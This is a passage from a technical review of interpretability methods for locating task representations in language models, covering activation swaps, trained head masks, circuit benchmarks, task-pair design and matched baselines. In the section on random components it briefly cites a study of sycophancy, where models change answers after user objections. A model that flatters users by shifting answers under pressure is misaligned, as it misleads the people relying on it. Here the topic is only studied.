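In the same-task test, the questions, the content and the mask all belong to one task, as in A(q, q, q). Swapping the selected heads raised average accuracy from 9.9% to 88.9%. Swapping the other half, with vectors from the same few-shot prompts, lowered it to 3.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in 14 subjects, accuracy was 18.0% before any swap, 37.8% after swapping the selected heads and 7.5% after swapping the rest. Park and colleagues conclude that the trained weights identify the heads relevant to the task.

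The unselected half is a poor control for this conclusion because training also determined which heads are in it. Every weight starts at 0.5 and falls when more of the stored vector would make the correct answer less likely, so a cut at 0.5 roughly separates the heads where the content helped from those where it did harm. The 85-point gap is between the best half found in training and the remaining heads. A random half of the heads would be a more neutral control.

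The heads with low weights may also include some that the task requires. A stored vector is an average over many prompts, so it contains little information about the current question. Suppose a head finds the right word in a list and copies it to the last token. Overwriting its output with an average would remove the answer, so training would push its weight towards 0. The head would then count as irrelevant, although the model can't answer without it. A low weight shows only that the stored vector does not help at that head, which doesn't rule out the head playing a part in the task.

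The researchers' test of the two halves also differs from the training conditions. Training adjusts all the weights together, so a low weight reflects a head's effect while many other heads are also receiving content. The control swaps only the low-weight heads, a condition that training never covered.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues restricted both the training and the injection to a third of the layers at a time. Accuracy on the 57 tasks was 81.5% with the first ten layers alone, 84.9% with the middle eleven, and 44.4% with the last eleven. The first and middle groups have no heads in common, yet each restores most of the accuracy. A head outside one successful mask can therefore belong to another, and the task information does not have to enter through one particular set of heads.

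### One task's content at another task's sites

For the inter-task test, Park and colleagues kept the evaluation task and its own content fixed and tried each of the 57 tasks' masks, so only s varies in A(q, q, s). They list the three best and three worst masks for each evaluation task. The table gives some of these results for Llama-3.1-8B, along with the accuracy before any swap.

| Evaluation task and content | No swap | Own mask | Best other mask listed | Worst mask |
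|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the adjective from five words | 9.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% (adjective from three) | 3.3% (verb from three) |
| Pick the verb from five words | 1.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% (verb from three) | 1.0% (adjective from three) |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 16.7% | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three) | 5.7% (last of five) |
| Alphabetically last of five words | 10.5% | 39.0% | 31.4% (last of three) | 0.0% (first of five) |
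| English to French | 0.5% | 81.2% | 80.7% (German) | 34.0% (person to instrument) |
| English to German | 1.2% | 68.2% | 71.4% (French) | 23.6% (previous item in a sequence) |

Accuracy at picking the adjective from five words falls from 94.3% with the task's own mask to 4.8% with the mask for picking the verb from five. The translation tasks are much less sensitive to the choice of mask. German content gives slightly higher accuracy at the French sites than at its own, and even with the worst mask, accuracy stays far above the model's unaided 1.2%.

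Park and colleagues conclude that, with the embeddings fixed, any difference in output comes only from which heads are selected. They also conclude that the heads have task-specific roles, which similar tasks share and dissimilar tasks do not.

The first follows from the design, as long as "selection of heads" doesn't mean only a change of place. If $S$ is the set of selected heads and $W^{(\ell,h)}$ is the matrix that carries a head's output into the residual stream, the swap directly changes what layer $\ell$'s attention adds to the stream by

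$$\Delta_\ell = \sum_{h \in S} W^{(\ell,h)}\big(t^{(\ell,h)} - o^{(\ell,h)}\big)$$

Each head has its own stored vector, so changing the mask changes which vectors enter the model, where they enter, and which of the model's own outputs are removed. The fixed content is a set of 1,024 vectors, and each mask selects about half of them. A function vector, by contrast, is a single vector that a researcher can move from one layer to another.

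The second conclusion has more problems. One is that some masks work badly on almost every task. In Qwen3-32B, the mask for naming a person's occupation is among the three worst for more than half of the 19 evaluation tasks. In Llama-3.1-70B, the mask for finding an organisation's name in a sentence scored 0.0% on all three translation tasks. A mask like that may just damage the model, so its low scores are weak evidence about which tasks share heads. The adjective and verb masks are better evidence of specificity, since each does very well on one task and very badly on the other.

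A task's own mask doesn't always select the best heads for it. On picking the alphabetically first of three words, the task's own mask scored 52.9%, while the mask from the five-word version scored 86.7%, so training had missed a much better set of heads. The ranking of masks therefore depends partly on how well each one was trained. Some dissimilar tasks also share a working mask. For example, the English–French mask scored 100% on giving the first letter of a word in lower case.

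### A trained mask can contain the task

The more serious problem is that Park and colleagues train each mask on correct answers, so a mask for picking verbs may itself be part of the instruction to pick verbs. If so, applying it to the adjective task would introduce a competing task, and accuracy would collapse even if the model normally used the same heads for both tasks.

They tested how much a mask can do by replacing the stored vectors with random ones, which contain no task information, and training the selection weights as before. Average accuracy on the 57 tasks was 82.9%, compared with 90.0% for the real vectors. Selection weights on random vectors thus produced about nine tenths of SITE's gain over the unmodified model, and did better than ten worked examples in the prompt.

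Random vectors can work because the formula for $\Delta_\ell$ lets training search a very large number of their combinations for sums that happen to push the model towards the right answers. Training can also switch off heads whose ordinary output interferes. Park and colleagues compare the random version to BitFit, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a network's bias terms (constants added at various points). They present the result as evidence that real task vectors help, and seven points is a real advantage. But they don't apply the same finding to their inter-task test, where it supplies a rival explanation.

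The random-vector result is limited because the experiment used continuous weights, and no corresponding score exists for yes-or-no masks. Training also fitted those weights to random content. A mask trained on real task vectors may need to contribute much less, because the vectors already provide some of what the model needs.

More evidence comes from tasks that the model failed in the donor runs. One task gives a word and asks for the capital letter that follows its first letter in the alphabet, so "microphone" should produce "N". With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B got this right 5.5% of the time. SITE, using vectors from that kind of prompt, raised accuracy to 99.2%. Accuracy at picking the alphabetically first of five words rose from 21.1%, about chance, to 89.7%. Accuracy at giving the last letter of a word as a capital rose from 20.9% to 94.0%. The stored vectors seem unlikely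 to have supplied a complete task that the model was not performing when they were recorded.

Park and colleagues also tried vectors from just one prompt, and the average over all tasks hardly changed (89.7%). This counts against the reply that averaging over 50 prompts collects faint evidence that no single prompt makes usable. A better reply is that the activations contain the rule, but other heads interfere with it, and the mask removes the interference. The results don't rule this out. When the task was to pick the alphabetically last of five words, which the model does badly, vectors from prompts with more examples improved SITE's accuracy, so the content contributes something even there. The trained mask would still account for part of the accuracy.

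The relative contributions of the content and the mask seem to differ between tasks. The three translation tasks all present an English word, and the zero-shot prompt doesn't mention a target language. With the French mask, French content produced correct French words 81.2% of the time, German content correct German words 71.4%, and Spanish content correct Spanish words 84.4%. The mask was the same in all three cases, so the content must have determined the language. In the list tasks, with the mask for picking an adjective from three words, adjective content led the model to the adjective in 96.7% of five-word lists, but verb content led it to the verb in only 1.0%. The content did not determine the answer here, but accuracy on the verb task alone can't establish whether the mask did.

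### Two proposed tests

Two further tests would help to separate the explanations. Both are proposals, and Park and colleagues report neither of them.

The first is to score the same outputs against the mask's task as well. The alphabetical tasks suit this because every list has an alphabetically first and last word, and the zero-shot prompt contains only the list. The same run can therefore be scored against either task's answer key. The published figures fill half of the table.

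| Content | Mask | Output is the first word | Output is the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of five | First of five | 84.8% | Not reported |
| First of five | Last of five | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Last of five | First of five | Not reported | 0.0% |
| Last of five | Last of five | Not reported | 39.0% |

In the run with "last" content and the "first" mask, the model gave the last word 0.0% of the time. If it usually gave the first word instead, the output followed the mask, and the model failed at "last" because it was doing "first". The 0.0% counts against the possibility that it chose words from the list at random, since it would then have given the last word about 20% of the time. It may also have produced words that were not in the list, which would mean that the wrong mask had only disrupted the model. The missing number is how often the model gave the first word, or A(first,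 last, first) in the notation used so far.

The adjective and verb tasks would need new lists for this test. The existing adjective lists contain four verbs, so a model that switched to picking verbs would have no single correct answer. Lists with one adjective, one verb and three nouns would give each task one correct answer.

The second proposal is to keep a mask fixed and change the content without retraining, which measures A(q, c, q) for a range of donor tasks c. If "first" and "last" content produce the same answers at the "first" sites, the mask contributes most of the difference between those two tasks. If the answers change with the content, as they do for translation, the stored vectors contribute most of it. Random vectors of the same size as the real ones would also be useful. The existing random-vector experiment trains a new mask for the random content, so it shows what a mask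 can learn to do but doesn't test the original mask.

### Other criteria for choosing sites

How much of the task a mask can contain depends on how the researcher chooses it. Todd and colleagues also use correct answers to rank heads by average indirect effect, but they don't use an optimiser to search for combinations of heads that produce those answers. They use the same heads for every task, so the choice of heads can't distinguish antonyms from capitals. This restriction may reduce performance. In Park and colleagues' comparison, function vectors reached only 33.2% on the 57 tasks, though the settings came from an older Llama model and may not have suited the newer one.

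Measuring components one at a time can miss effects that depend on several of them, and a benchmark offers some evidence of this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up standard tests for interpretability methods, including one track for finding circuits. The unit there is usually an edge, a connection through which one component feeds another. A method ranks the edges for a single task. The test then keeps only the highest-ranked edges and gives all the others the values they take on a different prompt. The score for a circuit $C$ is

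$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between two candidate answers, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. A circuit with $f = 1$ has the same logit difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and 1. They call it the circuit-model distance, and zero is the best possible value. Testing many sizes avoids dependence on one cut-off, such as SITE's 0.5.

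One of the tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, random rankings had a distance of 0.75, and swapping every edge individually reduced it to 0.02, but in Qwen-2.5 0.5B the same method only reached 0.49. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may partly explain the weaker result in Qwen. They also note that the effects of changing single edges may not predict the effect of changing many together.

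The method with the best overall results is faster and less exact. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate each indirect effect without performing the swap:

$$\text{indirect effect} \approx (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{recipient}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation. The strongest version averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, and its distance for Qwen-2.5 on the same task was 0.03. This version also scores each edge separately, so separate scoring alone cannot explain the poor result of the exhaustive swaps.

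The benchmark also includes trained masks, but their objective differs from SITE's. In simplified form, the two quantities that training minimises are

$$L_{\text{SITE}} = -\log p_{\text{mask}}(\text{correct answer})$$

$$L_{\text{circuit}} = D\big(p_{\text{model}},\, p_{\text{mask}}\big) + \lambda \sum_e |\text{mask}_e|$$

where $D$ measures how far the output probabilities with the mask are from those of the unmodified model. The second term penalises large masks, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty. If the model normally gets a question wrong, a circuit mask should preserve the mistake. The circuit-model distance likewise counts a circuit that outperforms the full model as an error. SITE's objective asks only for correct answers, and has no penalty for selecting half the heads.

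SITE could use a circuit-style objective, training each mask to match the model's few-shot outputs. On the next-letter task, those outputs are right 5.5% of the time, so training would not reward a mask for supplying the missing rule. The resulting masks would probably be less useful for getting a model to perform tasks, but they would be considerably better evidence about which heads serve a task during ordinary few-shot prompting.

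Matching the model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that a mask has found the parts the model uses. To test whether methods find those parts, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked the circuit's true edges above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. The mask method scored 0.74 and a version of attribution patching scored 0.81. Swapping each edge individually scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. The true circuits in Llama-3.1-8B aren't known, so SITE's masks can't be checked in this way.

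### Token positions

SITE always writes at the last token, so its masks vary only the heads. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied the token position instead. They used Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of several sizes, with few-shot prompts that mark each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They mainly inserted the task vector, which is the whole residual stream at one layer. For each task they chose the layer that worked best on 50 development questions. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B model they chose from eleven candidate layers, so the choice itself can carry very little information about the task.

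Vectors from the final colon, just before the answer, restored much of the model's few-shot accuracy on most of the 14 simple tasks. When Li and colleagues took vectors from the other formatting tokens ("Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A") and wrote each at the same token in a zero-shot prompt, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks. But once the prompt contained a full example, linear classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at every one of these tokens. The classifiers remained accurate on nine list tasks with the same vocabulary, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the result. Li and colleagues conclude that the model keeps track of the task throughout the prompt, but that a representation that can transfer to a new prompt forms only "just in time" for the answer.

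The matched-token design changes both where a vector comes from and where it is written. When a vector from "Q" fails at "Q", either the vector lacks usable task information or writing a vector at "Q" has no effect on the answer. Two follow-up experiments separate these possibilities. In one, Li and colleagues took the vector that worked at the final colon and wrote it at other tokens. In the Qwen3 models, writing it at several of those positions could also partly restore the task. In the other, they always wrote at the final colon and varied where the vector came from. Vectors from the colon after "Q" were partly usable on some tasks, although the model had not yet reached the new question at that point. Both effects varied considerably with the task and the model.

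The Qwen3 result shows why a site where a swap works need not be one that the model normally uses. Those tokens did not ordinarily hold a transferable vector, but they could affect the answer once they received one. Later layers can pass information from an earlier token to the last one through attention, so the inserted vector may have reached the answer by a route the model does not usually use.

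Tasks with two or more parts allow a cleaner comparison of content at a fixed site. In one such task, the model must give the antonym of the first item and the maker of the second, so that "opponent, iDisk" should produce "ally, Apple". A vector from the final colon generally supported only the first part. Li and colleagues then wrote vectors at the comma, after which the model has to begin the next part. Colon vectors gave a correct next answer in at most 0.4% of cases, while vectors from the matching comma in a few-shot prompt did so in 20% to 46%, depending on the model. Because the site was the same, the content must account for the difference. The figures suggest that the model forms a representation of the second part only when it is needed.

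When they repeated the main tests with function vectors, they ranked the heads again for each task and each token. The final colon was again the effective position in the Qwen3 models. They could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, possibly because its residual stream grows so large in later layers that the added vector is too weak.

All of these tests write at one layer and one token at a time, which limits what a failure can show. Task vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy on counting how many of three words are colours, in every Gemma 3 model and even with 32 examples in the donor prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results across several tokens or layers. If so, every site could fail this test individually even though the sites together hold all the information the model needs.

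## Choosing the evaluation tasks

The remaining slot in A(q, c, s) is q, the evaluation task. Researchers often take tasks from an existing collection, but the choice of tasks determines which explanations a result can rule out. Swapping antonym content into questions about capitals will almost always look specific, because a country name like Peru has no antonym. Whatever the content does, the model's answer will be wrong as a capital, and there is no correct antonym it could give instead.

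### What a pair of tasks needs

A pair of tasks is most informative when it meets four conditions.

1. The model can do both tasks before any swap.
2. The same input is valid for both tasks.
3. The right answers to that input differ.
4. The answers have the same format, including length, language and capitalisation.

If the model can't do one of the tasks, a failed swap is weak evidence about where the task information lies. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares sums written in digits with sums written in words, for 13 models. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. The overlap between the units most important for digits and those most important for words fell in the same order, from 0.145 for English to 0.069 for Italian, where 1 would mean identical sets. These models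 mostly can't do the Italian version, so its low overlap with digits doesn't show that models do arithmetic in different places for different languages.

The two tasks must have different right answers, but it is easy to accidentally choose an input for which the answers are the same. For example, the French for "table" is "table", so that word can't show whether the model is translating or copying.

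When a swap between tasks with matching formats succeeds, the shared format may be the reason. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests whether attention heads chosen on symbolic prompts also affect answers to prompts in ordinary English. They do to some extent, but both tasks ask for "yes" or "no", so the heads might handle the evidence or just the answer. A pair of tasks with different formats is therefore a useful second test after a successful swap. Matched formats are most useful when a swap fails, because a difference in format can't explain the failure.

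The table shows how this applies to some simple tasks when the swap succeeds, meaning that the model gives the donor task's answer instead of the recipient's.

| Pair | One input, two answers | Explanations it can exclude | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase, repeat | cat → CAT / cat cat | The content held a list of answers, since both answers depend on the new word | The content held only a form, such as capitals or two words |
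| Uppercase, antonym | hot → HOT / cold | A preference for one-word answers | A preference for capitals, or for copying the input |
| Antonym, French translation | salty → sweet / salé | A preference for one-word answers, or for copying | A preference for English or for French |
| Antonym, synonym | big → small / large | Copying, length, capitals and language | Lenient scoring, since many words have several antonyms and synonyms |

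Answers that are wrong for both tasks can also be informative. If swapping in content from the uppercase task makes the model answer "hot" with "COLD", the swap has transferred the capitalization but not the operation.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a mixture of this kind with antonyms and French. Their prompts gave three antonym examples, then two English–French examples, then a new word. When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors built from three kinds of prompt. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

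| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". If the researchers had tested only the English vector, the antonym relation would have seemed to transfer cleanly. The other two vectors show that function vectors also carry the language and layout of their source prompts.

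To build concept vectors, Opiełka and colleagues chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts illustrating the same relation, whatever the format. In each of four models, at most four of the top 20 heads chosen this way were also among the top 20 for function vectors. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats than function vectors, but they usually had a smaller effect when the formats matched and did very little on zero-shot prompts. The choice of evaluation format therefore affects which set of heads looks more like the task representation.

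### One position or all of them

In their May 2026 preprint *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang tested all 56 ordered pairs of eight tasks. The tasks were to put a word in capitals, give its first letter, repeat it, count its letters, double a number, label a word as positive or negative, give an antonym, and continue a pattern such as "A B A B A". Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 96–100% on each task when given five examples. The recipient prompt also had five examples of its own task, so the donor's content had to override them. A swap counted as transfer if the output was correct for the donor's task.

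Cheng and Zhang first averaged the activations from ten donor prompts and wrote the result at a single token. Transfer was 0% in all 28 layers. Yet from layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the task from the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy. They conclude that the model spreads the identity of the task over many tokens.

That conclusion is too broad because they didn't swap the prompt's final token, the usual site for function vectors and task vectors. They swapped the last token of the examples and the first token of the question at every layer, and a separator token at layer 14. Researchers mostly insert function vectors and task vectors into zero-shot prompts, so a swap at the final token might still have failed with five competing examples in the prompt, but the experiment didn't test this.

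They also added noise to the first token of the question, which reduced accuracy by 53–100% in layers 0 to 14. They conclude that the position is necessary for the task. But the token is part of the word that the model has to transform, so the noise may simply have hidden the question.

The swap worked much better when it covered every token in the examples. When uppercase content was swapped into repeat prompts, transfer reached 96% at layer 8, on 50 questions. Replacing only the example answers gave 94%, and replacing only the example inputs gave 0%. Across three task pairs that transferred well, replacing all the answer tokens (about 19) gave 90% transfer, while replacing ten chosen at random gave 10%. The best layer was about 30% of the way through each of the four models tested, though transfer on the uppercase and repeat pair ranged from 40% to 90%.

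Replacing every example answer is almost like giving the model a new set of examples, so the high figure is less surprising. But transfer was only 5% at layer 0 and 15% at layer 4, where simply replacing the examples might also be expected to work. Averaging over ten prompts with different words may do more damage in the early layers.

The 96% also comes from one of the best pairs. The paper reports a mean of 16.7% over the 56 pairs, although the published table of individual pairs averages 12.3%. Only seven pairs reached 50%. Even the uppercase and repeat pair transfers in only one direction. Repeat content in uppercase prompts produced no transfer, although the paper describes high transfer in both directions within this group of tasks.

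### Pairs without two distinct answers

Some of the pairs can't be scored unambiguously. These examples follow the paper's own definitions of the tasks.

| Donor → recipient | Question | Reported transfer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase → repeat | cat | 90–96% | None, since "CAT" and "cat cat" differ |
| Uppercase → double a number | 7 | 100% | The uppercase form of 7 is 7, so copying the question counts as transfer |
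| Double a number → uppercase | cat | 0% | Doubling "cat" has no right answer |
| Continue a pattern → antonym | hot | 30% | "hot" is not a pattern, so no next item exists |
| Repeat → repeat *n* times, with *n* = 2 | cat 2 | 100% | "cat cat" is also the recipient's own answer |

Cheng and Zhang suggest that the gap between uppercase and doubling arises because uppercase has a broad "single token" template, which fits into the narrower template for numbers, while the number template doesn't fit into the broad one. A simpler explanation is that the scoring counts a copied number as a success in one direction and makes success impossible in the other.

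At least 18 of the 56 pairs have no right answer under the donor task. As donors, doubling and pattern continuation have no right answer for any other task's questions, and sentiment and antonym have no right answer for numbers or letter patterns. Most of these pairs always contribute zero to the mean, so the mean is a poor measure of how often tasks transfer.

The extra pair in the last row involves a task that repeats a word a stated number of times. Transfer was 100% for two repetitions and 0% for three or four, which the paper presents as strong evidence that the number of output tokens must match. But a model with no intervention would also have scored about 100% for two repetitions by doing its own task.

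### Output templates or tasks

Cheng and Zhang propose that the swap moves an output template, such as "one word" or "word, separator, word", rather than an abstract task. Their main evidence comes from pairs with the same operation but different formats. When the donor examples ended in "CAT" and the recipient's in "CAT.", transfer was 0%. It was also 0% between "5" and "five" as answers to the letter-counting task, but 90% between "cat cat" and "cat, cat". They argue that an abstract task would transfer regardless of punctuation.

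These pairs can't test that argument because both prompts ask for capitals. The only difference that could transfer is the full stop, and the 0% result means that the donor's content never removed it. If templates moved, the full stop should have disappeared, since the donor's template had none. The comma result does fit the theory, because the recipient's comma disappeared in 90% of cases.

The sentiment variants have the same problem. Content from prompts labelled "positive" and "negative" transferred 100% of the time into prompts labelled "good" and "bad". Cheng and Zhang take this as evidence of an abstract sentiment template that is separate from the label words. But both prompts already set a sentiment task, and the transfer changed the label words in the output.

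A better test would vary the operation and the full stop independently. Suppose the donor's answers look like "CAT." and the recipient's look like "cat cat". After the swap, the output "CAT." would mean that both the operation and the full stop had transferred. "CAT" would mean that only the operation had, "cat cat." that only the full stop had, and "cat cat" that neither had.

One result suggests that an operation can move. Letter-counting content in uppercase prompts gave 100% transfer, though on only ten questions. Both tasks have well-defined answers, and a general preference for digits would not reliably give the right count. The result is also hard to reconcile with a strict requirement for matching formats, because one answer is a digit and the other is a word in capitals.

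The paper is inconsistent about token counts and controls. Its conclusion says that matching token counts drive transfer, but an appendix rules out token alignment because the matched pairs it lists transferred only 0–10% of the time. The main text also says that random content, noise and shuffled positions all gave 0%, but the table it cites shows 55% for shuffled positions on uppercase and repeat, compared with 95% for the correct positions. An appendix attributes the 55% to vectors that happened to land in compatible places. A simpler explanation could also fit the result, namely that uppercase content anywhere in the examples pushes the model towards capitals.

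### Close and distant comparisons

Even when both tasks have clear answers, the result depends on how closely related the tasks are. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives an early example from GPT-2 Medium. One task was to supply the missing name, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The other listed three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The texts have little in common, but both tasks require the model to select an item from the prompt and copy it. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%.

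They then added two tasks less closely related to the first two. One was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the other was to name capitals. The circuit for the year task had 18 components, three of which were also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. The circuit for naming capitals had 16 components, four of which were in both the name and colour circuits. All four were among the seven heads that copy the answer to the last position.

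A useful set of evaluation tasks needs both close and distant comparisons. If a researcher tests whether the heads in the name circuit are specific to that task by comparing it only with the colour task, most of them look general, and a successful swap could hide whatever is particular to names. Using only the task about years would make most of them look specific, including heads that would serve any task that involves copying.

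The percentages are rough because the circuits differ in size and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap. Measured overlap also depends on the cut-off. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the overlap between neurons for symbolic sums, code and word problems rises and then falls as the sets grow.

Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the colour task, where the model's accuracy was 49.6%. It always chose one of the three colours, but often the wrong one. In the name task, certain heads stop the model from copying the wrong name. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the wrong colours, along with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. They had to know the wrong colours to do this, so the gain doesn't show that the model could have found the answer that way. Better evidence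 of reuse is that the later copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the name circuit predicts, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compare a graded set of tasks. One is to calculate "2 * 1 + 3". Another asks for the same calculation in words, which changes the vocabulary but keeps the operation. A third asks the model to spell out "2 * 1 + 3", which keeps the input but removes the calculation. Others concern grammar and word meaning. In five models, the circuits for calculating in digits and in words were similar, but the circuit for spelling out was different. The kind of ability a task required explained the similarities between circuits better than its vocabulary did.

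Comparing calculating with spelling out is more informative than comparing arithmetic with grammar, because it holds the input fixed. But Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. For spelling out, that token is "two", and producing it is much easier than calculating 5. The circuits could therefore differ partly because one task is harder.

### Prompt variants and held-out tasks

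Changing the wording while keeping the task fixed tests whether an effect depends on the prompt. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that give examples. They looked for heads whose output, when unembedded, gives words that describe the task, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two prompt styles shared an average of 73% of these heads. Similar tasks also shared many of them, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

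The selection rule accounts for some of this pattern. A head qualifies for a task if, in at least 10% of prompts, its top ten tokens include a word from that task's list. The lists for naming the country of a park and the country of a landmark are nearly identical, so the same heads are likely to qualify for both. A head may also produce "city" just by copying it from a prompt that contains "capital city". A head shared by two tasks needn't produce the same words for both. One head produces "cities" for capitals and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

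The swaps are stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one style or wording and wrote them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Accuracy improved by similar amounts whichever style or wording the outputs came from, although the share of task performance recovered ranged from about 10% to 90% across tasks. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect on capitals. Currencies and capitals are a good pair because any country is a valid input for both tasks and the answers differ. Scoring the control runs for currency answers as well would show whether the outputs carried the currency task or had no effect.

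A kind of prompt held out when choosing sites is a harder test than rewordings of the prompts used to choose them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* chooses heads on symbolic prompts and tests them on English ones. It compares them with an equal number of heads chosen on English prompts, to show how well heads selected for the new prompts can do. A larger version of the test adjusted the donor values to the English prompts, so only the choice of heads was independent of those prompts. The paper cites work by Nainani and colleagues in which variants of the name task reused the original circuit but needed additional connections.

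Held-out tasks test whether an explanation can predict new results. Cheng and Zhang say that transfer is predictable within a group made up of uppercase, repeat, letter counting and doubling. But they identified this group from the same results it is supposed to predict. Even within the group, five of the twelve ordered pairs had 0% transfer. A real test would fix the rule before applying it to new tasks, such as reversing a word or removing its vowels. Both tasks give one-word answers and work on almost any word, so a failure to transfer would count against a rule based on output format.

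## Matched baselines

Suppose a swap raises accuracy on capitals from 5% in an untouched run to 60%. The two runs differ in several ways, because the researcher has written a vector of a certain size into certain sites, usually after searching for settings that work. A matched baseline is a second intervention that copies all of this except the one factor under test. Each baseline below rules out a different explanation for the gain.

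| Baseline | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The recipient's own activation, written back into the same run | The code itself changes the output |
| The donor's content at random components, matched in number and layer | Any components at that depth would do |
| A random vector of the same length | Any push of that size would do |
| A donor from the same task with other items | The content carries the answer to one item instead of the task |
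| A donor from another task | The content carries only what few-shot prompts have in common |
| The donor's content from another layer | Anything from the donor run would do |
| Equally thorough fitting at random sites | The search produced the effect, whatever the site |

### Writing a run's own activation back

If a researcher writes an activation back into the run it came from, every logit should stay the same, apart from rounding. A larger change means the code has a bug. It may count token positions from the wrong end, or save a vector before normalisation and write it back afterwards. The other baselines can't replace this check, because a misplaced write affects both the real swap and its controls.

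Averaged vectors need another baseline. The average of fifty activations is not a state the model produces on any single prompt, so it may lower accuracy even when it carries the right task. Averaging activations over zero-shot prompts and writing the result into a zero-shot prompt shows how much accuracy is lost to averaging alone.

### Random components

A random set should contain the same number of components from each layer as the selected set. Otherwise, the random set may have little effect only because many of its components are at the wrong depth.

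Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied why a model changes its answer after a user objects or supplies evidence. They used attribution patching to rank MLP neurons and attention heads by their contribution to the change, then copied the values of the top-ranked components from a run with the user's message into a run without it. On one set of factual questions, copying 5,000 components recovered 63–85% of the shift that the message had produced, depending on the model and the kind of message. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing, whether they were drawn from the whole model or had the same number of components in each layer as the selected set.

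The layer-matched random sets are a better control than sets drawn from the whole model. On another dataset, the highest-ranked neurons in three of the four models were most numerous in the final layer, and a random draw from the whole model would include few neurons from that layer. But the layer-matched sets still differ from the highest-ranked neurons in how much their activations change. Attribution patching tends to select components that change a lot between the two runs, while many random neurons hardly change, so swapping them can't have much effect. A stricter control would also match the size of the change.

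Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, compared selected heads with random heads matched only in number. The task was to complete a pattern of arbitrary words, in which the third word repeats the first under the rule ABA and the second under ABB. With no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed ABA in 1% of prompts. Copying in the outputs of 16 selected heads from prompts with ten examples raised accuracy to 56%, while doing the same with 16 random heads gave 0.5%.

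The leading selected heads were in layers 12 to 25, counting from 0, while the random heads came from all 26 layers. Nearly half of them would therefore be in the first twelve layers on average. This rules out the explanation that any 16 heads would do, but leaves open whether 16 other heads in the second half of the model might. Wessel also excluded heads that had passed an earlier significance test, so the random sets represent the remaining heads and not the model as a whole. (SITE's unselected heads are a more extreme case, because training had placed them in that half.)

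### Random vectors and zeros

Wessel also built a function vector for each rule, multiplied it by 25 and added it at layer 12. The control was a random vector of the same length.

| Rule | No injection | Function vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 1.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| ABB | 11.0% | 88.5% | 0.5% |

A large push in an arbitrary direction doesn't produce the rule. On ABB, it even removed most of the accuracy the model had without help.

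However, the random vector is a weak baseline. Gemma 2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and a random vector's cosine similarity with any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. It therefore hardly moves the activation along the directions that later layers respond to. Wessel also tried 30 combinations of layer and strength for the function vectors but reports the random vector at only one of them. This unequal tuning is unlikely to matter here, because the gap is more than 80 points.

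The scores for the two rules provide a stronger argument. A zero-shot prompt contains only two words and looks the same under either rule. If both function vectors had the same effect, making the model repeat one of the two words, their accuracies on ABA and ABB could add up to at most about 100%. They add up to 174.5%, so the vectors must carry something that differs between the rules.

Random vectors can do much better when the model already has what it needs to answer. In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, Tai (2026) added misleading text to maths problems and kept those that the model solved without the text but failed with it, so accuracy before the swap was 0%. Tai then replaced one layer's activation at the first generated token. The "clean" vector in the table comes from a run on the same problem without the misleading text.

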